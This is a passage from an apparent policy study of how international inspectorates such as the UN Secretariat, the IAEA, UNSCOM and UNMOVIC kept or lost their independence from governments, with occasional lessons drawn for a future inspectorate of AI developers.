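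In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to honour the Tribunal's awards. The statute the Assembly had adopted for the Tribunal made its judgments "final and without appeal" and let it order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision. The Assembly could remove a Tribunal member only if all the other members agreed that he was unfit. Because an advisory committee would not have had such powers, the Court concluded that the Tribunal was a real court and its judgments bound the parties. The UN was a party to each case because the Secretary-General signs employment contracts on its behalf, so the Assembly, as a UN organ, had to respect the result.

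The governments that wanted to withhold the money had two serious objections. The first was that the Charter never mentions a staff tribunal. The Court replied that the power to create one followed from the need to run an efficient Secretariat, and that an organisation devoted to justice could hardly leave its staff without a remedy when national courts were closed to them. The second objection was that the Assembly has power over the budget. The Court replied that the Assembly may refuse new spending but must pay debts that the UN already owes.

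The Court's opinion stopped governments from using the budget to undo a judgment in an official's favor. But the Court did not review the eleven dismissals, and it accepted that the Assembly could change the Tribunal's rules for later cases. The Assembly had already done so on the day it asked for the opinion.

Under the original rules, the Secretary-General could refuse to reinstate an official only in exceptional circumstances, when he considered it impossible or inadvisable. The amended rules allowed him to pay compensation instead whenever he decided this was in the UN's interest. The Tribunal could normally award no more than two years' net base salary, but could go higher in exceptional cases.

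An official who won might therefore receive compensation without getting the job back. This is a serious gap for an inspectorate, because a government can have a particular inspector taken off a case even if a tribunal later finds the dismissal unlawful, and the organisation pays the compensation. Permanent contracts had not protected Lie's officials from dismissal, but they gave the officials grounds for a claim, and the Tribunal ensured an independent hearing.

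### The screening programme in American courts

The loyalty programme lasted more than thirty years after the 1953 crisis, until two Americans who worked in neither intelligence nor diplomacy challenged it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the case of David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization (WHO). He had applied in 1970 for a six-month job writing a monograph, and WHO hired him after the government cleared him through a full FBI investigation. When he applied again, WHO would not proceed until he submitted to another check. WHO had a screening agreement with the United States and apparently with no other country.

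The court found that the order punished lawful speech. The order's grounds for doubting someone's loyalty included "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition, terms broad enough to cover peaceful calls for radical change. The government replied that the board only gave advice, which WHO could ignore. The court thought WHO was unlikely to offer someone a job after an adverse finding, and noted that nothing in the record showed international organisations routinely disregarding such findings. A person who hoped to work for WHO would therefore avoid saying things that the Constitution allowed.

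William Hinton's case shows how delays in a clearance procedure meant to protect American interests could work against them. Hinton, an American agricultural specialist who had written several books on China, worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia. He received clearances in 1980, 1981 and 1982, but the 1983 clearance did not come, and the organisation told him that it could not complete his appointment without one. He returned to the same project that year as an employee of the Chinese government.

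Hinton received his clearance in April 1984, after he sued. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania still let the case continue and found the order vague and too broad. According to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, a legal note on the ruling, the court also barred the government from advising international organisations about the loyalty of any US citizen. The Office of the Federal Register still publishes the order, with amendments up to 1978 and no sign of a formal repeal.

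These rulings protect future inspectors less than they might seem to. Both courts declined to decide whether the president may screen citizens for international jobs at all. They objected to the order's wording, and the First Circuit stressed that a doctor's work fighting disease had little to do with national security. The government would have a much stronger case for screening an inspector of weapons or the most capable AI models. Courts might uphold a narrower order that covered espionage but not political opinions.

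### The Soviet challenge

In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet Union attacked the idea of an impartial official, whereas the American investigations had concerned individuals. The columnist Walter Lippmann reported that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told him in Moscow that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". On this view, an official who claimed to be neutral in the Cold War was deceiving either himself or others.

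The dispute grew out of the UN operation in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld, in a one-paragraph mandate, to give the Congolese government military assistance. The province of Katanga seceded, and the central government split into rival groups, each claiming to be the lawful government and each backed by different UN members. The resolution required Hammarskjöld to consult the government but gave him no way to decide which group that was. Almost any decision about the UN force, including a decision to do nothing, would help one side or another.

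In September 1960 Khrushchev asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people representing the Western, communist and neutral states. All three would have had to agree before the Secretariat could act. If every official takes sides, it makes sense to acknowledge the sides openly and give each a representative. Rival governments may find it easier to trust a balance of known interests than the good character of one person they don't know.

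The plan would have made it very hard to run a disputed operation, since any of the three political representatives could block it. Officials below them, whose promotion would have depended on the three, would also have had good reason to find a patron among them. Hankey's 1919 plan for national secretaries at the League had the same drawback, and the San Francisco conference had already rejected a cabinet that would divide the Secretary-General's responsibilities.

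Hammarskjöld replied to Khrushchev in his Oxford lecture of May 1961. He accepted that everyone has sympathies but denied that these must decide how a person acts. He distinguished two meanings of neutrality. In the first, an official stays out of political controversy altogether, as League officials mostly tried to do. The Charter does not allow this, because under Article 98 the Security Council and the General Assembly can give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets him raise threats to peace on his own initiative. In the second, which Hammarskjöld held that the Charter requires, an official may take controversial decisions but must not let any national interest or ideology influence them.

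Hammarskjöld described several ways to reduce the role of the Secretary-General's personal judgment. The Secretary-General can look for guidance in the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions, and can consult governments privately through their missions in New York. For the Congo and the UN force in Egypt, Hammarskjöld also used advisory committees of states with different political positions. The Secretary-General should report to the Council and the Assembly as fully as possible and ask them to decide whenever a decision is possible. Some choices will still remain, and for these Hammarskjöld relied on integrity, by which he meant respect for law and truth.

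Some Western critics concluded from the same quarrel that the Secretariat had moved too far ahead of its member states and was adding to the tension between them, so governments should staff it with their own officials. Hammarskjöld compared giving in to this view to the Munich agreement of 1938. He died in a plane crash in September 1961 on a mission to the Congo. The member states kept a single Secretary-General.

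### Who judges whether an act was neutral?

Hammarskjöld's test depends on the official's own judgment, since nobody else can inspect his conscience. In the lecture, an official has done his duty if he "knows himself to be free" from personal influences. But a biased official may be just as sure that he is free from them. Avenol, for example, may well have believed in 1940 that he was serving Europe.

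Hammarskjöld also said that if integrity brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of his neutrality. This is true only if the official has acted with integrity, which is the point in dispute. Unfair decisions also anger governments, so a great power's opposition does not prove that an official is impartial or biased. Still, an official who never annoys any government should probably arouse suspicion.

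Hammarskjöld's comparison with judges leaves out much of what makes people trust courts. A judge usually has to give reasons in public. The parties can ask a judge with a personal interest to step aside, and they can often appeal. In the Congo, the only bodies that could correct him were the Security Council and the General Assembly, where the governments in the quarrel had votes. The International Court of Justice doubted in 1954 that the Assembly could act as a judicial body even in a staff dispute, partly because the UN was itself a party.

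The practical steps in the lecture are therefore more useful than its appeal to conscience. Outsiders can check whether an official followed precedent, consulted both sides, reported the facts that went against his conclusion and treated similar cases alike. These checks can expose unequal treatment, though they cannot prove that he had a clear conscience.

An inspector usually has an easier task than Hammarskjöld had in the Congo, because whether a facility contains undeclared equipment is a factual question, and a second team can sometimes check the finding. Inspectors' work is more like his when they choose which sites to visit first or decide whether an incomplete record is suspicious. They could record their reasons at the time so that a reviewer could examine them later.

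### Officials on loan and the Yakimetz case

Some governments wanted the UN to replace its career service with one made up mainly of officials on loan for fixed terms. They were reluctant to release people for long periods and tended to regard an international official as a representative of his country. In the lecture, Hammarskjöld warned against letting short-term officials make up more than about a third of the Secretariat's staff. He feared that the organisation would then struggle to work as an international body, especially if the lending governments doubted its principles.

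A limit on the overall share of seconded officials can still let them dominate one nationality's staff or one department. A staff of 900 could include 200 seconded officials and remain well under the limit. Those 200 might include every national of one powerful state, which would then control the careers of all its citizens in the organisation. They might also fill most of the posts in one sensitive department, as the weapons inspectors whom governments later lent for Iraq did. A useful limit would also have to apply to each nationality and each department.

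The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows what a seconded official risks. Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN in 1977 on secondment from his government and worked in Russian translation and then in programme planning. In February 1983, with about ten months left on his contract, he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN barred him from its buildings. His superiors thought well of his work, and he asked for a career appointment. Staff with five years of good service were supposed to receive every reasonable consideration for such an appointment. The UN let his contract expire in December, saying that it had been based on a secondment.

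Yakimetz lost before the Administrative Tribunal in 1984. His case then reached the International Court of Justice through a review procedure that the Assembly had created after the 1954 opinion. In 1987 the Court declined to overturn the Tribunal's judgment, with three judges dissenting. A United Nations study of practice under Article 100 singles out the dissents of Judges Schwebel and Evensen for their treatment of what the organisation owed its staff.

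The UN had a reasonable case, because governments will not lend officials to an organisation that keeps them against the lender's wishes. But the result gave governments a power that the Preparatory Commission had refused them in 1945. A government could not formally veto the hiring of its nationals, but if it seconded them, it could decisively influence whether they stayed. Every seconded colleague could see what had happened to Yakimetz when he left government service, so Moscow did not need to give him an instruction that broke Article 100.

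### Independence without permanent posts

By the time the Court ruled on Yakimetz, the UN's account of independence had changed. In 1986 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, told an Assembly committee that independence depended on an official's sole responsibility to the Secretary-General and, through him, to the international community, and not necessarily on a permanent appointment. He said staff would remain independent as long as they knew the organisation would protect them from interference, prosecution, loss of freedom or death.

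He had reason to emphasise physical safety. The United Nations study records that governments were arresting and detaining UN officials more often, and that some were interfering in the contracts between officials and their organisations. The General Assembly repeatedly asked the Secretary-General to intervene in person. Sanctions have since become another threat to international officials. But officials on short contracts need job security as well as physical safety. Protection from arrest would not have helped Yakimetz, who was safe in New York and needed a job.

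Governments also influenced staffing in less visible ways. In 1986 a group of eighteen experts from member states reported that political and other pressures on the selection of staff had damaged the UN's personnel policy. The group wanted the Secretary-General to protect the head of personnel from such pressure, including pressure from other senior UN officials. A rule against instructions from governments does little to stop a colleague from passing on a government's wishes.

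In one disciplinary case from those years, an official gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without telling them where it came from, so they could not discount it as one government's view. The Secretary-General censured him in writing, finding that he had become an instrument of unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. Requiring staff to record their contacts with governments would be a simple precaution that would work without anyone having to judge their motives.

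A shortage of money also limited the service. The Assembly endorsed substantial staff cuts, and the group of experts wanted a larger proportion of junior professionals. Pérez de Cuéllar agreed that the organisation needed new staff, but said its finances did not allow him to lift a recruitment freeze. The freeze also held back efforts to appoint more women. A budget crisis of this kind can weaken a career service even when nobody gives staff improper instructions, because the organisation keeps the people it already has and governments that can afford to lend staff become more useful to it.

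The struggle over senior posts also continued, as it had at the League. The General Assembly had declared that no post should be the exclusive preserve of any member state, but the group of eighteen could not agree on specific measures to enforce this. From 1997 one French national after another led UN peacekeeping, and from 2007 one Chinese national after another led the department for economic and social affairs. Each may have been well qualified, but when a post repeatedly goes to the same nationality, the Secretary-General is in practice choosing from one country's candidates.

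## The nuclear inspectors of the IAEA

In 1946, before any international organisation had nuclear inspectors, a group of American experts doubted that able scientists would want the job. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, advised the State Department to seek an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry, such as the plants that made material for bombs, and leave the rest to nations and companies.

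The consultants thought that inspection alone could not work while nations ran rival programmes. They also expected an Authority that did its own engineering to attract much better people than "any purely policing organization" would. They wrote that it should recruit internationally and that a mixed staff would help each nation feel close to the organisation.

They gave no evidence for the comparison, though it is plausible. Engineers who only check other people's plants have less chance to invent anything, and their knowledge may fall out of date. Nobody tested the idea, because the Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States put to the UN later in 1946.

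The IAEA, which began work in 1957, took a middle course. Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, the agency promotes nuclear research, trains scientists and helps members obtain materials and equipment. It also applies safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material is not used for military purposes. A physicist can therefore join an organisation that does much more than police. But the inspector's job is still close to what the consultants thought would put good people off. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff. To see a particular operation, they must ask the operator to carry it out.

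### Recruitment, pay and secrecy

The agency's Director General appoints the staff, and the Statute makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. As at the UN, he must also give due regard to recruiting from many countries. Unlike the UN Charter, the Statute also requires due regard for members' contributions to the agency, which gives the states that pay most an argument for more posts.

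The Director General also has less freedom than the UN Secretary-General. He works under the "authority" and "control" of the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. The Statute reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the states with the largest nuclear industries help supervise the official in charge of inspections. An AI agency on the same model would always have the United States and China on its board.

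NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021) reports about 2,560 employees from over 125 countries. Only a few hundred of them are inspectors, and the rest are administrators, laboratory scientists, safety specialists and other staff.

The IAEA's Statute requires it to keep permanent staff "to a minimum", and the agency has never relied on the permanent careers that the League's reformers wanted in 1930. Most professional staff join on fixed-term contracts, usually of three years at first, and leave within about seven, although the agency keeps some experienced people for longer. New inspectors take a course lasting several months, with exercises at a working nuclear plant, before they inspect on their own. This turnover lets the agency keep hiring people who know the current technology, but it also loses inspectors soon after they have become skilled at the work.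 Many go back to a national ministry, laboratory or nuclear company. Mantoux's objection to the League's seven-year rule therefore applies to them too, since an inspector in the last year of a contract has a reason not to annoy a possible employer.

Salaries follow the UN scale. Member states share the cost of safeguards in roughly the same proportions as they fund the UN. In a member state, the agency and the government each pay their own expenses, and the agency also pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. Only a non-member state has to reimburse the agency in full. In most cases, then, an inspector's pay does not depend on the state under inspection.

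Governments also pay for specialists, known as cost-free experts, to work at the agency. Most of them develop equipment and methods in Vienna and do not inspect. The arrangement gives the agency skills it could not otherwise afford, but a government that pays for an expert has usually helped choose that person, and only some governments can afford to pay. An AI inspectorate would be strongly tempted by such offers because it would struggle to match the salaries AI developers pay.

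Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. Under the model agreement, the agency may pass specific information about a country's safeguards only to the Board and staff who need it for their duties. It may publish a summary if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

The model agreement also limits how much routine inspection the agency may do. At a reactor, the limit is one sixth of a man-year, which comes to 50 days of one inspector's work. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly limit in inspector-days is

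30 × √E

where E measures the nuclear material at the plant or passing through it in a year, whichever is greater. For plutonium, E is simply the weight in kilograms. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, the full-time work of three people, because the agreement counts 300 days as a man-year. A plant with four times as much could receive only twice as many days. For small plants of this type, the limit never falls below 450 days.

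With these limits, the agency can estimate how many inspectors it needs, and a government knows roughly how many to expect. If inspectors become suspicious and want to come more often, they must consult the state before making a special inspection, and they need its agreement to see additional places. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration.

### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

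The 1956 Statute gave states little say over who inspected them. The agency would designate inspectors (assign named officials to a state) "after consultation" with that state. The inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" that their task required.

Consultation soon turned into something closer to consent. Under the IAEA's early rules on inspectors, a state had 30 days to answer a proposal and could object to an inspector at any time. The model agreement, which the agency drew up in the early 1970s for states that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires it to "secure the consent of the State". A set of teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) puts the procedure under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". It works as follows:

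1. The Director General sends the state the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state replies within 30 days.
3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state, which should then grant any visa as quickly as possible.
4. If the state objects, the Director General has to propose somebody else. The state may also object years after accepting an inspector, and the agency must then withdraw the designation.
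5. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action".

A state can object to an inspector without giving a reason. Silence does not count as acceptance, so a government can also delay an inspector without formally refusing. But under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that the agency has offered to states since 1997, a state that has signed accepts an inspector automatically unless it objects within three months.

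Governments have some good reasons for wanting a right to object to particular inspectors. They are letting foreigners into sensitive sites, and they may suspect that one of them works for an intelligence service. Like the UN, the agency has no investigators of its own who could find out whether that is true.

However, the remedy against abuse is weak. The Director General has to show that refusals are both repeated and harmful, and a state can do a lot of damage before both are clear. Suppose a state has accepted 100 inspectors, six of whom are enrichment experts. If it withdraws its acceptance of five of those experts, the agency can still fill every team from the remaining 95 inspectors, but it has lost most of the people who would notice something odd in an enrichment plant.

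If the Director General goes to the Board, its members can demand urgent action from the state. They can also find that the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted material, and report this to the Security Council. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the member states can suspend a persistent violator's privileges. None of these measures brings back a particular inspector, and all depend on a vote by governments, some of which may be the state's allies.

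### Iraq before 1981

Iraq used its right to object to inspectors as a way to select them by nationality. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Later that month Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned from the inspectorate, told a US Senate committee that Iraq had for years accepted only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors.

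Israel and the United States had little reason to trust a report from the Soviet and Hungarian inspectors at the reactor. Iraq had in effect chosen them from a single alliance, and the Soviet Union was one of Iraq's main arms suppliers. The inspectors may have been honest, and Richter's testimony does not show that they hid or missed anything, but the value of even a good inspection to a rival government depends partly on who was allowed to take part.

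The agency could not insist on teams of mixed nationality, an obvious safeguard, while Iraq could refuse each proposed member. The Board could have treated this pattern as repeated refusal but did not, perhaps because inspections were still taking place, which made it hard to say that Iraq had impeded them. A better rule would let a state object to individual inspectors but not to every national of a country or group of countries.

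### Iran and the inspectors

Iran has mostly used its right to object to inspectors after accepting them. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 of them. The agency replied that it still had enough inspectors to do its work.

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more inspectors, this time without making that claim. Grossi, the Director General since 2019, said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including experts on enrichment. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but condemned it as a serious blow to the agency's work. Iranian officials linked the decision to pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany at the Board. By that account, Iran was punishing inspectors for what governments had done. The Board did not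 make Iran take the inspectors back.

Since June 2025 Iran has had less need to object to individual inspectors, because it has kept all of them out of its most important sites. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped verification in Iran when the attacks began, that the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June and that Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June.

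Some inspections resumed after Iran and the agency reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the facilities the attacks had not hit. According to an Iranian news report, IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, he called this access "welcome" and noted that inspectors had to give advance notice.

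A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again. By November Iran had still not let anyone from the agency into the sites bombed in 2025. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said Iran would allow visits to the damaged sites only if the war ended permanently and its other demands were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Grossi said that without access the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear work was peaceful.

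The two sides explain the deadlock differently. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's repeated assurance that no technical obstacle prevented a visit and that his inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect and treated the victim as the culprit, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

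Najafi has a point about how the trouble started. Inspectors were working in Iran until the attacks, and one of the four governments now demanding their return had bombed the sites they wanted to see. A government at war will also worry that its enemies might learn from an inspector's report which equipment survived. But Iran's argument doesn't explain what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and Iran had removed experienced inspectors nearly two years before the bombing. Iran also gains something from outsiders not knowing how much of that uranium it could still use.

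The inspectors lost access because Iran came to see their work as part of a conflict with the states that read their reports, not because someone had bribed or instructed them. Better contracts or stricter oaths would therefore not have helped. If relations between Washington and Beijing became hostile enough, either government might come to see foreign inspectors at its AI developers in the same way.

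### The Niger documents and ElBaradei's third term

The agency's best-known disagreement with a powerful state concerned Iraq. In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade, and argued in part that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Washington gave the agency copies of documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that outside experts agreed with the agency that the documents were "not authentic". One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. ElBaradei added that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

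This was a hard test of the agency's independence, since the United States was its largest contributor and clearly wanted a different answer. Judging the documents was easier, because anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could check the finding, and American officials did not seriously defend the documents. ElBaradei therefore didn't have to ask governments to trust his character, as Hammarskjöld had done over the Congo. After the invasion, American search teams found no revived nuclear programme either.

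The Bush administration later opposed a third term for ElBaradei. Its official reason was that the heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms, but this was probably not the whole reason. American officials also resented his stand on Iraq and thought him too soft on Iran. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the administration had listened to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats in search of material to use against him. By then the quarrel was mainly about Iran, so it is hard to tell how much the Niger finding mattered.

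The United States failed to block ElBaradei's reappointment. It had one vote on the Board and no veto, and it could not find a rival candidate whom enough other members would support. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him. The absence of a veto did more to protect him than any rule about outside instructions. An ordinary inspector whose contract is about to end has no such protection, because no board of governments debates the renewal in public and no newspaper follows it.

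### Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General

The Security Council veto did matter in 2026, because Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who led the IAEA, ran for UN Secretary-General while still in office. His second four-year term at the agency runs until December 2027. To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). These five countries are also the recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three of them were pressing Iran at the agency's Board during the campaign.

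The obvious criticism is that Grossi needed all five of these governments to accept him while he was reporting on disputes in which they had a strong interest. In October he told the Security Council that access for inspectors was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). That month, none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members in one of the Council's straw polls, as ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reports. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who led most of the polls, also headed a UN body, the Conference on Trade and Development, but it does not inspect anyone, so a government had less to gain from influencing her work.

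The content of Grossi's reports gives him a fair defence. Iran is legally obliged to admit inspectors, and any Director General would have had to say so. He had also made statements that suited Tehran better, welcoming Iran's cooperation in November 2025 and saying in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. In its November report the agency asked Iran only for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Praise from governments is weaker evidence. The EU (2026) endorsed the agency's "professional, independent and impartial work" at the Board's September meeting, but European governments were a party to the dispute with Iran.

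Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Grossi omitted or softened anything because of the election; they would need to see the drafts. A candidate may also adjust what he says without noticing, and a government that dislikes a report can now attribute it to his ambition even when the report is accurate.

The agency's promotional work created a second conflict of interest. C5N's *Carrera por la Secretaría General de la ONU*, an Argentine report on the seventh poll, says that the president of Panama promised Grossi his country's vote in recognition of the agency's help in creating a centre for cancer treatment and nuclear medicine. Panama may have been grateful for a useful project, and nothing in the report suggests a bargain. Still, the agency's mix of tasks, which makes it more attractive to scientists than a police force would be, also lets its head do favours for governments whose votes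 he may want later.

Grossi came second in that poll, with nine votes in favour, four against and two without an opinion. All members used ballots of the same colour, so nobody could tell whether a permanent member had opposed him. The C5N report named China and Russia as his most likely opponents. In the ninth poll, on 20 November, three permanent members voted against him, according to Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). The Western powers had quoted him with approval at the agency's Board the day before. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the American ambassador then called on candidates without enough support to "step aside".

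Grossi was still in the race for the tenth poll on 30 November. He received seven votes in favour and eight against, and three permanent members again opposed him, according to *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (Wagenheim, 2026). The ballot was secret, but only two of the five permanent members are not Western, so at least one of the United States, Britain and France must have voted against him. If he had been trying to please all three, he had failed. But the vote is weak evidence about his conduct at the agency, because governments also had views on the candidates' region and sex.

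The contest was still open on 1 December. Grynspan had eleven votes, but two permanent members opposed her. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General was due to end on 31 December, and the American ambassador had begun to talk of a caretaker.

The agency's Statute does not stop a Director General from seeking another office while in post. A new AI inspectorate could require its head to resign before running for any job that an inspected state can block, or bar them from such jobs for some years after leaving. Either rule might deter some ambitious candidates, but governments would have one less reason to suspect that a report was written to win a state's support.

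## Two inspectorates for Iraq: UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and every missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and the Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. UNSCOM's inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected from November 2002 until just before the American and British invasion in March 2003.

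UNSCOM and UNMOVIC both had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and both looked for the same kinds of weapons. But governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid their salaries, while UNMOVIC hired its own. The two bodies therefore provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison of seconded and directly employed inspectors, although much else changed between 1998 and 2002.

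### Borrowed staff and hired staff

Governments lent UNSCOM inspectors, helicopters and equipment free of charge. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months of its creation, and it could hardly have hired one so quickly. It also had very little money. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, an official review of both bodies, UNSCOM's first head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, told the Security Council in October 1991 that he had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales and used it to pay for aircraft and other services that governments had been lending. By then it might have been able to pay inspectors too, but it continued to borrow them.

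Even UNSCOM's deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on secondment from the US State Department, as he says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). UNSCOM also had a group of commissioners, who gave advice and sometimes took part in inspections. They were supposed to serve as individuals, but according to the review, most echoed their countries' views. One of them, Hatt, was a commissioner for about three years while holding a senior job in the defence ministry of a permanent member of the Security Council (*Misunderestimated Arms Control*, 2001).

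Security Council resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and made the new staff subject to Article 100, the UN Charter's ban on outside instructions. Trevor Findlay, in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, says the change was partly an attempt to keep national intelligence agents out of the teams. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, headed UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) allowed experts on government salaries only in special circumstances and with his express approval.

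Governments lost some influence over staffing and some knowledge of it. When a member of the British parliament asked in October 2002 how many British people worked for UNMOVIC, the minister replied that there were seven "as far as we are aware". According to Hansard (2002), UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government whom it hired or what their qualifications were.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
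|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experts on loan from governments, many for a single mission | UN employees on fixed-term contracts, plus a roster of specialists on short UN contracts |
| Pay | From the lending governments | From the UN, out of Iraqi oil revenue |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; the rest learned on the job | Several weeks for every inspector before deployment |
| Nationalities | Expertise first, with a wide spread where possible | More weight on a wide spread; people of 55 nationalities had trained by February 2003 |
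| Reporting line | Chief inspectors reported straight to the head | Chief inspectors reported to a director of operations, who answered to the head |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Intelligence | Close cooperation with a few governments | One entry point, and information could flow only inwards |

The heads of both bodies reported to the Security Council. Under UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence, governments could give secret information only to Blix or to a single office. The head of that office could share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. UNMOVIC would give the governments nothing in return, though its staff could ask them to clarify a point or tell them what kind of information would help. The rule couldn't completely stop information from reaching governments, since an intelligence service could infer from a question about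 a particular factory that the inspectors were interested in it.

### What UNSCOM achieved

UNSCOM destroyed or accounted for far more weapons than its critics usually remember. A panel of experts chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed its work for the Security Council in early 1999. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had also supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals.

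Most of this work was destroying weapons rather than finding them. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, pointed out that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed, and that the inspectors had finished destroying the missiles before 1993 and the chemical weapons before 1994.

The biological programme was a harder test, because Iraq denied having one. UNSCOM put few people on it at first. But foreign companies and governments told UNSCOM what they had sold to Iraq, and the inspectors compared those sales with Iraq's declarations. Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had made biological agents.

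In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons and led the inspectors to a large cache of documents at a farm. Iraq's first admission came a month before Kamel left, although people often credit him with the whole discovery. UNSCOM later had Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, destroyed along with some 22 tonnes of growth medium.

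Secondment probably helped here. UNMOVIC says many countries sent UNSCOM their best experts in the early years. Very few people have made biological agents in bulk or loaded them into weapons. They come from a handful of states, usually from government programmes. The close contacts that later damaged UNSCOM also gave it information that Iraq could not easily explain away.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

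In January and February 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left Iraq, newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi government. The Washington Post published the fullest account on 2 March, reporting that American agents had worked in Iraq as UN technicians for about three years and had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system that could pick up Iraqi military communications. The newspaper said UNSCOM did not know. American officials acknowledged giving UNSCOM intelligence support but said the support was for disarmament.

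Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had led some of the most confrontational inspections, gave a different account from the two heads of UNSCOM. He said UNSCOM itself had started listening to Iraqi communications in 1996, with Ekéus's approval, to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In 1998, he said, the Americans took over the operation and passed on little of what they heard. He blamed Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, for letting them.

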